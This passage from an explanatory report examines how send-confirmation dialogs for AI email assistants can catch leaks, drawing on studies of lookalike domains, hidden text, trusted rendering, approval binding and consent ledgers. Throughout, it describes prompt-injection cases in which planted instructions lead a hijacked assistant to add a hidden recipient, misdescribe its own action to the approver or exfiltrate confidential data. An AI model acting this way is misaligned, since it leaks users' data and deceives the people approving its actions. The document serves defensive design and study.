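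People could be better or worse at checking their own outgoing mail than at judging links. The manager knows whom she meant to write to, while a person judging a link may know nothing about its sender. But most people have heard that links can be dangerous, and few suspect the recipients of a reply they asked for.

### Misdirected email without an attacker

People regularly send email to the wrong address without any help from an attacker. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts cases in which an organisation emails personal data to the wrong address. In the last quarter of 2024, these made up 21% of the incidents reported to it, more than any other type, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). Early that year, they made up 18% of 2,970 incidents, or about 535 in three months, according to Fieldings Porter's *ICO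 statistics on data security incidents*.

Other regulators report the same pattern. Misdirected email was still the most common type of breach in Guernsey in early 2026, according to ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*. In Australia in the first half of 2025, it made up 44% of the breaches that organisations attributed to human error, according to Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*. Most Australian breaches came from malicious attacks, so misdirected email made up a much smaller share of all breaches.

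Ireland's figure is higher, but it includes paper letters put in the wrong envelope. Correspondence sent to the wrong recipient accounted for half of all notified breaches in the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Irish regulator also separates out 731 notifications under its rules for electronic communications. In 22% of these, someone had recorded a customer's details incorrectly, and messages then went to the wrong email address or phone number. Comparing the recipient with the details on file wouldn't have caught those errors, because the file was wrong.

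None of these figures is a miss rate, because regulators don't know how many emails people sent correctly or how many wrong addresses they noticed in time. The ICO also warns in *Incidents reported to us and what you can do to stay secure* (2024) that its data cover only incidents that organisations discovered and reported. Leaks to attackers are probably even less likely to appear in the data, because an attacker won't point out the mistake.

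Szurdi and Christin avoided the reporting problem by collecting misdirected mail themselves. For just over seven months in 2016 and 2017, they accepted every email sent to their 76 misspelled domains. Nearly all of it was spam. After filtering, they estimated that three of the domains would receive about 3,585 genuine emails a year meant for somebody else. They projected that 1,211 similar domains with unknown owners received about 800,000 a year, or roughly 660 each.

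The study's small sample of stray emails included visa documents and medical records, so people don't reliably check the address even when the contents are sensitive. Some stray emails, though, came from services whose users had mistyped their own address when signing up, rather than from careless senders. The study also leaves out mistakes before the @, such as choosing the wrong colleague from a list.

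An earlier count is less reliable. In 2011, the security consultancy Godai Group registered domains that left out a dot from a company's address and said it had collected more than 120,000 emails in six months, according to eWeek's *Cyber-Scammers Exploit Typing Errors to Intercept Email, Phish Details*. Szurdi and Christin point out that Godai didn't report how many domains it used or discuss whether it had removed spam, which made up most of the email they collected in their own study.

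These senders had typed or picked the address themselves a moment earlier. The manager's assistant filled in the field for her, so she has even less reason to check it, and the attacker chose the address to look right at a glance.

### Labels, warnings and typing tests

Mail programs already have several ways to draw attention to a recipient, and they would help the manager to very different degrees.

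An "external recipient" label marks any address outside the user's company. It helps when a message should stay inside, for instance if the assistant adds a stranger to a note for colleagues. But the real supplier is external too, so in the manager's reply the label would appear on both the right address and the wrong one. Someone who writes to outside firms all day will see the label on most of her mail and will probably stop noticing it.

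A first-contact warning appears when an address is new to the user. Mail programs often show these warnings on incoming messages, but the same check can run on outgoing ones. It would distinguish the two Fenwick addresses, provided the software treats an address as known only if the manager has written to it. If the software also treats addresses that have written to her as known, the attacker's email last week was enough to prevent the warning.

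Most of these warnings are still false alarms. In the earlier invented example, the assistant drafted thirty emails a day and one in 10,000 contained a leak. If 5% of the drafts, including every leak, went to new addresses, the manager would see about 500 harmless warnings for each leak. She would get three warnings every two days, a twentieth of the number of ordinary dialogs, which may be few enough for her to keep reading them.

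Autocomplete can prevent typing mistakes by suggesting addresses the user has written to before, though Osterman Research says it also makes the wrong person easy to choose. Autocomplete doesn't protect a user whose assistant puts an address straight into a tool call, so the software would have to compare that address with the user's past contacts.

Code can do this comparison well. Szurdi and Christin use a standard measure, the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another. Each change adds, deletes or replaces one character, or swaps two neighbours. The attacker's "fenwlcktimber" is at distance one from "fenwicktimber", so a program could flag it as a near copy of a domain the manager already uses. All seven lookalikes in *URL Inspection Tasks* are also at distance one from the real name. A simple check against the right list would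 have flagged all of them, while most people with only a tooltip fell for them. The check would miss "fenwick-invoices.example", which is far from the real domain by this measure but looks plausible to a person.

The closest measurements of how such aids affect people again come from studies of links. *URL Inspection Tasks* compared the tooltip with two conventional aids, one passive and one active, and with tasks that required people to highlight or type the domain. The averages below weight the seven lookalikes equally.

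| Aid | Average share who fell for a lookalike | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Tooltip only | 79% | 61.1% to 91.3% |
| Passive aid | 53% | 33.3% to 68.3% |
| Active aid | 58% | 30.0% to 80.8% |
| Highlighting the domain | 46% | 14.3% to 75.0% |
| Typing the domain | 16% | 6.7% to 25.4% |

The typing task clearly worked best, and it worked better than the tooltip for every lookalike. The order of the other three is much less certain, because several of their percentages seem to come from very small groups (14.3% is one person in seven) and the highlighting task did worse than both conventional aids on "facebok" and "sharep0int".

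Explaining an address also helps. In *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021), 153 people judged whether links were safe. They were right 65% of the time when the software highlighted the domain, 83% with a short summary of facts about the link and 93% with a full report. A manager who sends thirty emails a day won't read a report or type out the domain for each one, so an assistant would have to reserve either aid for the few addresses that look suspicious.

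### When the user knows the recipient

If the manager notices the attacker's address and deletes it, the reply still leaks the competitors' prices to the real supplier. No check on the recipient would catch this, because the supplier's address is correct, familiar and the one she expected to see.

Shared channels make this kind of leak easier to miss. Suppose the furniture company and a haulage firm use a chat channel called "oak-deliveries", and the assistant posts the quotes there. The manager has seen that name every day for a year, but she can't tell from it that the haulage firm added a freelance driver last month, or that the driver also works for the timber supplier. An attacker who is already in the channel can get the quotes by planting an instruction to post there, without needing a lookalike address.

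An approved partner raises the same difficulty. An auditor, for example, may be entitled to some files and not others. People also make this mistake without an attacker involved. OVIC's *Case Study*, from the privacy regulator for the Australian state of Victoria, lists both wrong attachments and wrong recipients among the email errors the regulator hears about most. In all these cases, a familiar name may reassure the user when she should be reading the message, and a "known contact" label could make that worse.

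### When the task is to write to a stranger

Sometimes the user expects an unfamiliar address. The manager might ask her assistant to find three new timber merchants and request quotes. Every address will be new to her, so a first-contact warning will appear on each message and won't help her tell a wrong address from a right one. She has no earlier correspondence to compare the addresses with, and a fixed list of permitted recipients would block the task.

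She could check whether each domain matches the merchant's name, but that is weak evidence. Plenty of small firms use a free mail provider, and an attacker can register a domain that matches an invented firm perfectly. If the assistant took the address from a web page that the attacker wrote, looking at the same page again will only confirm it.

In this situation the contents of the message are often a better guide than the recipient. A first request for a quote needs a type of wood, a quantity and a delivery date. It should not include existing suppliers' prices, whoever receives it, and the manager can see that without knowing anything about the address.

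That doesn't work when the stranger needs private information. A patient who asks an assistant to register her with a new clinic expects the draft to include her medical history and to go to an address she has never used. If a planted instruction has changed only the address, nothing else in the message will look wrong. She can phone the clinic to confirm the address, as long as she doesn't take the number from the page where the assistant found the address.

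## Does the dialog show what will actually be sent?

In most of the cases so far, the purchasing manager could have found the leak by reading the draft closely. But she can read every word on the screen and still approve a leak if part of the message is out of view, if the dialog shows the assistant's description instead of the message, or if the message changes after she approves it.

Faults like these weaken a confirmation even if people review as well as before. In the earlier example with Yan's participants, the leak risk would rise from about 0.46% to about 0.73% if the dialog failed to show the leak half the time.

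### Content that is out of view

Dialogs have little room, so designers fold earlier messages in a thread behind a small button, cut long text after a few lines and show an attachment as a file name. This helps in ordinary mail, since few people want to reread a thread before answering it, but the software also sends the hidden parts. If the assistant put the competitors' prices among the quoted messages at the bottom of the reply, the manager would see only the delivery date.

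An attachment can hide even more, because a name like "delivery-schedule.pdf" is no evidence of what the file contains, and a hijacked assistant may be able to choose the name.

Formatting can also hide text that isn't folded away. An email can contain white letters on a white background, letters too small to see, or invisible characters, and the mail program sends them with the rest of the message.

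This problem is older than AI assistants. Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Re*, studied encrypted email, which only the sender and the intended recipient should be able to decode. They showed that an attacker who had obtained someone's encrypted messages could hide them in a harmless-looking email to that person. When the victim replied, their mail program quoted the decoded messages, still invisible, and so sent them to the attacker.

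Seventeen of the 19 mail programs tested with one encryption standard were vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, as were 21 of the 22 tested with another. These counts include attacks that tricked people into signing hidden statements rather than leaking secrets.

An assistant's send dialog can hide part of what the assistant will send. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, by the security company Invariant Labs, reports that the confirmation for a WhatsApp message in the code editor Cursor appeared to contain only "Hi", while private data lay off the screen to the right. The company's *MCP Security Notification* reports that Cursor's dialog for another tool left out part of the input even when the user expanded it. Both findings date from April 2025, and Cursor's dialog may have changed since.

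### A description in place of the message

A dialog can also show a summary instead of the message, such as "Reply to Fenwick Timber confirming delivery on 12 March". If the assistant wrote that summary, an attacker who controls the assistant also controls what the manager reads about the message.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem for assistants that operate a web browser. Ordinary dialogs describe an action using a label on the web page and text from the model. An attacker can influence both, so the attack works whenever the action's true details, such as its recipient and amount, are harmful but the description matches what the user asked for. Irshad and colleagues instead generate the description from the true details and the user's own instruction.

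In one test case, the user asks to save a bank transfer as a draft. The only button on the page is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it makes the transfer. If the dialog copies the label, the user sees a request to save a draft and has no reason to refuse.

In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a user asks an assistant to email a report to their boss. The assistant has been hijacked and adds a blind copy to the attacker. Its description of the email is accurate except that it leaves out the copy. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the assistant's description and refused it when they saw a card built from the actual tool call, which listed both addresses. One model approved the description because the action "matches the user's request exactly", then refused the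 card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

No approver could have caught the blind copy from the description alone, because a description that leaves it out can be identical to an honest description of an email that has none.

Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in a form that services can use to ask users questions through the Model Context Protocol. They set up two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another, that produced the same request. Both payments went through once the request was accepted. The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different channel, so the weakness matters where developers use the form for such requests anyway.

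A summary from a separate program can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues, whose design gives the reviewer a summary of an action's consequences, call that summary a new point of trust. They leave the question of whether people would catch a false summary to a future study.

### Building the dialog from the tool call

With trusted rendering, ordinary code that the assistant can't influence reads the pending tool call and builds the dialog from it. If the call includes a blind-copied recipient, the dialog shows that recipient, regardless of what the assistant wrote about the email.

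To test this, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every consequential tool call must pass through. The gateway's card lists every recipient in its title and flags any address that is new to the user. It replaces invisible characters with visible marks. It puts any names the assistant chose for parts of the request in their own section, so that they can't be mistaken for the card's own labels. It collapses the assistant's explanation under a label that marks it as untrusted.

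The card also cuts off long values, with a warning and a button to expand them. This is better than cutting them off silently, but a user may still have to click to see all of a long email, as on ChatGPT's card.

The blind-copy email was one of 23 attacks in the test. Others swapped the recipient for a lookalike, padded a message with blank characters or claimed the matter was urgent. The test also included 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as an email to two people the user had named. The 15 models, from nine companies, each judged every request four times per view.

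| What the models saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card built from the tool call | 98% | 16% |

Every model improved. Their individual catch rates ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card.

Most of the false refusals came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled the message bodies with placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the description. Of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 cited the placeholder, because a model could see that, for example, a "report" was only placeholder text. Without those refusals, the false-refusal rate would be about 2%. The flaw explains little of the improvement in catching attacks, because the card's catch rate would be 92% even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder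 counted as a miss.

The size of the improvement depends on which attacks the researchers chose. When the models saw only the description, they caught no hidden recipients, forged descriptions or padding, because the description showed no sign of them. But they caught 96% of the attacks that used a lookalike character in a web or email address, because the assistant had repeated the suspicious address in its description. A test with more attacks of that kind would have shown a smaller benefit from the card. With the card, the models did worst on plausible substitutions, such as two swapped digits in an account number, but still refused 88% of them.

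No people took part in this test. The results show that the card contains the information an approver needs and that current models use it. They don't show how often a person would use it, because a model processes every line of the card each time and a person may not.

The card's contents matter as much as who builds it. The card that Irshad and colleagues describe shows the type of action, the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any uploaded file, but not the body of a message. Those details cover most of what matters in a payment, but in the reply to the timber supplier, the card would leave out the paragraph of competitors' prices.

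Kodathala and colleagues tested partial displays on a simulated approver, a program with assumed rates of overlooking each kind of change. When the assistant described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past the approver with a card that showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card. The exact figures depend on the assumed rates, but whatever the rates, an approver can't notice an extra recipient or a changed body that the card doesn't show.

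### Tying an approval to one exact message

Even if the dialog accurately shows the message the assistant is about to send, the software could send a different one after the user approves it. Suppose the software records the manager's click only as permission to reply to Fenwick, then lets the assistant write the tool call again. A hijacked assistant could show her a clean draft, then send one with the prices added.

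European payment law already deals with this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers the codes people use to confirm online payments, and calls its solution dynamic linking. Each requirement has an equivalent for email:

| Rule for a payment | Equivalent for an email |
|---|---|
| The payer sees the amount and the payee | The user sees every recipient, the whole text and the attachments |
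| The code is specific to that amount and payee | The approval is specific to that exact message |
| Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code | Any change to the message cancels the approval |
| The payment provider protects the displayed information from tampering | Trusted code builds the dialog |

The middle two rows describe binding, which ties an approval to one exact action. Software can do this with a digest, a short string computed from the complete tool call that works like a fingerprint. If *M* is the message the manager approved and *M′* is the one about to go out, the software sends *M′* only if the two digests match:

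*H*(*M′*) = *H*(*M*)

The digest changes if someone replaces the "i" in "fenwicktimber" with an "l" or adds a paragraph of prices. With a good digest function, an attacker can't in practice find a different message with the same digest.

In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the user's phone signs the digest, and the gateway then sends its own stored copy of the message. If the assistant resubmits the request with any change, the gateway rejects it. Each approval expires and works only once. In their scripted tests, attacks that swapped the approved action for another always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to an exact action, and never succeeded against the gateway.

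Many developers build on software that doesn't ensure that the action a user approves is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's model and tools and pauses for approval. They could measure this in eight. Three kept to the approved action, and one did so unless someone could edit its stored sessions. In the other four, whoever resumed the paused task, other software that ran later, or a saved message history could change the action after approval.

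These results apply to the approval functions that the runtimes provide, and a careful developer can add the missing checks. The researchers didn't audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, or test any finished email assistant for this fault. Their finding is a reason to ask how a product stores an approval, since the manager couldn't discover this fault by looking at the dialog.

Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, tested four agent products, chosen because they handle approvals in different ways. In two of them, an approver reviewed a mock transfer of 20 units, a second user then replaced it with one of 2,000 units to a different destination, and the software carried out the replacement. One of the two was vulnerable only when a particular set of permissions let the second user edit the pending request.

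The other two products show that developers can prevent such mismatches. A February 2026 version of OpenClaw displayed only part of a command for approval but ran all of it. The next release rejected the same request. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents rejected changed actions in both versions that Kumar tested. In these tests, showing the complete action and comparing it again just before it ran blocked the attacks and still let legitimate actions through. Kumar scripted the approvals and used harmless stand-ins for the actions, so the results are evidence about software, not about how people review email.

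The final comparison also has to cover everything that matters. Irshad and colleagues' browser card rechecks the action type, destination, recipient and amount when the action runs. This would catch a switch to a different payee but, as described, would miss a paragraph added to an email to the same recipient.

Approval may not need to happen on a separate phone. Kodathala and colleagues compared their phone-based card with a card displayed by trusted code on the assistant's own computer. The results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and the other three differed because only the phone version let users approve similar actions in advance. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, and a separate phone would matter more against one that did.

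### A draft that leaks before approval

Some software sends data out while it is still preparing the confirmation dialog. A draft can include an image stored on someone else's server, and a program that displays the draft requests the image from that server. If the request contains private text, the data has left before the user can press Cancel.

*Notion AI*, a January 2026 report by the security company PromptArmor, found that the assistant in the workspace app Notion saved its edits to a document before the user approved them. An instruction planted in a CV could therefore leak a confidential hiring document whatever the user answered. An outside reporting service closed PromptArmor's vulnerability report as not applicable, and Notion learned of the problem only after that. It had fixed the problem for document edits by the night *Notion AI* was published.

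PromptArmor also found that drafts in Notion Mail could leak data through images, although the Mail assistant seemed able to read only the pages a user had mentioned. PromptArmor advised Notion to stop loading outside images automatically in both places. A plain-text preview avoids this kind of leak and reveals text that formatting would hide.

### What the reader still has to know

Kodathala and colleagues used a computer program to prove that their gateway carries out an action only if the user has approved that exact action. The proof needs three assumptions: an attacker can't register a device in the user's name, the page that displays the card can be trusted, and the user decides from the card rather than from the assistant's explanation. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, the program found an attack. Engineers can work on the first two, but the third depends on the person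 reading the card.

The researchers estimated how much the third assumption matters by replaying 609 task-and-attack combinations from AgentDojo, a public test set that covers office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each, the assistant falsely claimed to be doing what the user had asked. A simulated approver that saw only the assistant's description let 54% of the attacks through. With the trusted card, an approver that compared the card with the task let through 3%, all of them actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval. An approver that believed the assistant's explanation whenever it was on the screen let through 54%, the same share as without the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

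The 15 language models behaved like the careful approver. Removing the explanation from the card changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions. A person might behave like either approver, and might behave like the less careful one more often as approval fatigue sets in.

The models also had help that the manager may not have. Along with the card, each received the user's original request verbatim and an instruction to approve only what the user had asked for. The manager may be approving a reply between two other conversations, an hour after she requested it. If the dialog showed her request beside the draft, she could more easily see that the paragraph of prices was an addition.

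That would help less with the half-sentence saying the supplier's oak is "about 6% more expensive than our best current quote". Even if the card showed it in full with the right recipient, and the software sent exactly that text, only the manager would know whether she wanted the supplier to have that number.

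## Which dialog designs help people catch more?

Trusted rendering shows the user the actual message instead of the assistant's account of it. The user still has to notice what is wrong with the message, and some leaks aren't visible there.

### An approved auditor and an ordinary file

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the assistant follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

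Each part of that request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor, the assistant is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. To notice the problem, the user has to connect the send with the copying several steps earlier and with their original restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Highlighting the recipient wouldn't help, because the recipient is correct. Opening the file would help, but a prompt that shows only a file name gives the user no reason to open it.

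Their remedy is a dialog called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software outside the assistant's control records each tool call and keeps track of where the contents of every file came from. If the assistant writes a new file *z′* from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the recorded origins *L* of all of them:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The file therefore stays linked to the raw rows even if the assistant renames or reformats it. When the assistant asks to send the file, the dialog shows the user's restriction word for word and puts the file's history beside the exact pending action. Just above the buttons, it displays a notice that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that notice. The dialog doesn't label the action a violation, so she has to compare it with her restriction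 herself.

The inheritance rule is deliberately broad. It covers even a file that contains only totals, because totals are calculated from the raw rows, so a useful ledger must also show whether the assistant summed the rows or copied them.

### Four versions of the same prompt

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported testing the ledger against three simpler dialogs. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each dialog. After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them on harmful requests. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

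The simplest dialog gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact contents of the tool call. A third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as that log but organised them around what would happen if the user approved.

| Dialog | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension score |
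|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger may be no better than the log at preventing leaks, although people decided about five seconds faster with it. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The 31-point gap between the short description and the ledger is much harder to attribute to chance, even with only 20 people per group.

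Part of that gap may exist because the first two dialogs didn't display the user's restriction and the other two did. The results don't separate the effect of the log from the effect of displaying the restriction. Quoting the user's request beside the draft is easy to build, so it seems worth trying before a full ledger. It may help real users less than it helped the volunteers, because real users wrote the request themselves and may remember it.

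Volunteers did no better with the ledger than with the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a file with a complicated history, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The volunteers were also given correct statements to read, but the software behind the ledger does not catch every violation. In a separate test without people, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, and 60 of 80 when the attacks had been adapted to it. When it misses one, the user sees a dialog that is well organised but lacks the crucial sentence.

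In the earlier leak-risk example, the short description would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.60%, and the ledger to about 0.32%. Both figures are probably too low for real use, where far fewer than half of all requests are malicious. At the volunteers' rates, a purchasing manager with thirty drafts a day would spend about 17 minutes approving them with the ledger and 8 with the short description. She would also wrongly stop about four messages a day with the ledger, instead of two or three. She might accept the extra time and errors for files going to an auditor, but probably not for lunch invitations.

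### Asking only when something is unusual

One way to limit the burden of a demanding dialog is to show it rarely. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 agent products they reviewed adjusted its prompts to the risk of each action. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" level, which OpenAI's help page listed by September, comes close to doing this.

Prompts may work better when they are rare. People heed browser phishing warnings, which are rare and usually right. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) reports that people's attention to a warning recovers after they go some time without seeing it.

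Experiments with assistants haven't yet shown that interrupting people less often helps them catch more. In Yan's study, neither a screening model nor standing rules helped people block more, although the rules cut the prompts from 18 to about 11. In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, asking only about flagged messages made no clear difference. The sessions were all short, so they couldn't show a benefit that builds up over months of fewer interruptions.

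Selective prompting also gives users no chance to catch leaks that the filter misses. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. It missed seven of the harmful ones, and raised an alarm or gave an inconclusive result on seven of the harmless ones. If those rates held for ordinary email, the manager would see about two unnecessary prompts a day instead of thirty, but about 6% of leaks would go out without a prompt. The test cases were scripted, so the rates in a real mailbox could be quite different.

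### Permissions with limits

Li and colleagues' permission tool, ConLeash, reduces prompts by reusing a person's earlier answers within limits. It offers choices that restrict which files the assistant may attach and who may receive them, whereas an ordinary "Always Allow" would cover every future email.

It describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. A call runs without a prompt only if an earlier permission covers all four. In one of the study's tasks, an agent emails a project update to colleagues at acme.com, as the user asked, and then emails confidential revenue data to a contractor and a vendor. A user who had allowed only acme.com addresses would get another prompt before the agent sent the revenue data.

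Sixteen people compared ConLeash with an ordinary dialog by supervising recorded agent sessions. They gave lasting permissions in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. Those permissions let 41.9% of tool calls run without another prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

The study doesn't report how often participants refused the harmful steps with either dialog. Its case for better safety is that every lasting permission had a limit, and exceeding that limit triggered a new prompt. But a user who clicks Allow on that prompt without reading it still leaks the data.

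ConLeash reliably detects when a new prompt is due. In tests without people, it flagged all 1,440 calls that exceeded an earlier permission. In 50 real work sessions by six developers, it flagged 278 of 291. These figures don't measure how many dangerous actions it caught, because exceeding a permission isn't the same as causing harm.

Users can also write absolute rules, which ConLeash enforces even if they later click Allow. Participants wrote 48 rules in everyday language, and the software correctly enforced 45. The rule language doesn't distinguish internal from external addresses, so users can't guard against leaks through calendar invitations with a rule that bans adding outsiders.

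If the purchasing manager's permission covered only the timber supplier's real domain, she would see a prompt when the assistant added the lookalike address. But a reply to the real supplier alone that contained the competitors' prices could go out without a dialog if the software didn't class those prices as more sensitive than what she had approved before.

### Delays and typed confirmations

Other designs make the user do something before the button works. No published experiment seems to have tested this in an AI assistant's send dialog, so the evidence comes from studies of software warnings and phishing links.

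In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues told people they were reviewing online games, then showed them a dialog that seemed to come from their own computer. In one experiment, the dialog asked them to install software from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". The best designs reduced risky installations by up to half.

In another experiment, a game asked either for access to all the player's files or for permission to store a harmless website cookie. Some people had to wait while an animated highlight led to the permission, and others had to retype the permission.

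| Before the person could say yes | Approved access to all files | Approved the harmless cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 10 of 37 (27%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Highlight and ten-second delay | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| Retyping the permission | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

These designs also made people give up on the harmless request, as the last column shows, so the middle column alone overstates how well they work. Doubling the delay put people off both requests about equally. Only retyping clearly helped people tell the two apart, and only after the researchers excluded those who knew they were granting access to everything. Someone who wants to send an email would probably persist more than someone offered an unfamiliar game, so send confirmations might cause fewer false refusals.

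Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested what happens once people are used to a dialog. Participants repeatedly dismissed the same box for two and a half minutes, or about 22 times in some groups. Then a line of text in the box changed to tell them to press "No". With the plain dialog, 14% did so the first time, compared with 59% with a delay and an animated highlight, 58% when people had to swipe the mouse across the text, and 74% when they had to retype it. The first swipe typically took 37 seconds because people had to work out what to do, but with practice it took less than five.

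In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied how many times people saw the dialog before it changed. Repetition cut the share who noticed the change in a plain dialog to a third. It also weakened some of the attention-getting designs, but not the two that made people interact with the text.

*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment and found a smaller benefit from the swipe. After twenty dialogs, 37% of people noticed the change with the swipe and 15% without it, compared with 55% and 21% in the original. Busse and colleagues then ran a version with 1,236 people, some of whom earned a few cents for each genuine message they accepted and lost their whole bonus if they accepted a suspicious one. Having money at stake lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. This is mildly encouraging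 for email, where users have more to lose than people in most experiments.

*URL Inspection Tasks* shows that making people do more in a dialog doesn't necessarily help them catch more. Across all the types of phishing link in that study, 74% of attacks succeeded against people with no special help. When people saw the address again and had to confirm it, much as they do in a send dialog, 57% still succeeded. Having them drag pieces of the address back into place did no better, at 61%. The dragging took effort, but people could complete it only by reproducing the address in front of them, so it didn't reveal that they had meant to go somewhere else.

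In the tasks that brought the rate down to 35%, people had to identify the site they were about to visit. If someone typed the real company's domain and the link led elsewhere, the software could point out the difference. A send dialog could likewise have the manager type her supplier's domain. She would type "fenwicktimber", and the software would report that one of the addresses contains "fenwlcktimber" instead. The tasks added seven to ten seconds on average and caused some false alarms, and the researchers recommend using them only occasionally.

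*Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025) tested two restrictions on suspicious links in a simulated inbox. Some of the 1,320 participants had to wait two to five seconds before a link worked. Others could open it only by clicking the true address inside a warning. The study found that directing people to the address worked better than making them wait, and that combining the two worked best. But the restrictions also deterred people from clicking a harmless link that the warning had wrongly flagged.

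All these designs direct attention to something short, such as a publisher's name or a web address. Designers could use them for a new recipient or an attachment, but they wouldn't help the manager notice half a sentence about timber prices in a 120-word email. People won't retype an email that long, and a five-second wait doesn't ensure that they read it.

### Highlighting recipients and private data

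A coloured highlight takes the user no extra time. In the installation experiment, yellow text on black worked surprisingly well on people seeing it for the first time. Among people who had dismissed the dialog many times, however, 15% noticed the changed text with the highlight and 14% without it. A highlight that appears only for a new recipient or unusual data might keep its effect longer than one on every message, because people would see it less often.

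Highlighting private data also requires software that recognises it. A program can find card numbers by their format, and it could mark a list of competitors' quotes. It would have more trouble with "about 6% more expensive than our best current quote", which contains no name and no price. Most of the leaks detected in AgentLeak were of this kind. If the highlighter marks a harmless phone number but misses that sentence, the manager may assume the rest of the draft is safe.

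### Undo windows

An undo window lets the user cancel a message if she realises her mistake within seconds of clicking Send, for example when she sees the message in her outbox. None of the experiments described here measured how many leaks this would stop.

Holding a message for ten seconds after the user clicks Send probably helps only if something makes her reread the draft, since she may have missed the prices in it the first time. A longer hold, with a second notice that names any new recipient, would give her a better chance of catching the leak, but it would also delay legitimate mail. The software would have to keep the held message out of the assistant's reach, because a hijacked assistant might otherwise release it early or remove the notice.

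### Practice with simulated attacks

Companies can also train reviewers. The best evidence about assistants comes from the experiment by a different team, also Li and colleagues, that compared three levels of warning about hijacked agents. Over 90% of the people who noticed an attack with either of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers suggest a "security flight simulator", in which people face fake attacks and learn from their mistakes.

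The researchers didn't retest the participants who promised to be careful, so the study doesn't show whether they improved. The figure also leaves out everyone who missed the attacks, and they need training most. Bad experiences with AI were more common among participants who noticed an attack (81%) than among those who didn't (65%). Those experiences may have made them more alert, or wary people may be better at noticing and remembering failures.

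Busse and colleagues found that people who lost more money on their first mistake made slightly better choices afterwards, but the relationship was weak. Petelka and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies' simulated phishing training worsened how staff responded to attacks.

For send confirmations, a company could occasionally put a fake leak into a draft, block the message from being sent, and tell the user immediately if she approves it. This would make bad drafts less rare, which should help people look for them. The company could also measure how often its own staff catch the fakes, much as Anthropic did in its test of coding commands. It is unclear whether people would keep reading carefully or just learn to recognise the fakes.

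### When a warning reassures people

Users' opinions are a poor way to choose between these designs. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), almost all the students were unhappy that an agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. That is a good reason to provide a preview, but it doesn't show which preview would help users spot a leak.

People may like a safeguard more when it hasn't worked. In the experiment with hijacked agents, participants who missed the attack often trusted the system more afterwards, and this effect tended to be stronger with more prominent warnings. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among participants who got the interrupting alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant on average (4.59) than those who noticed it (3.96).

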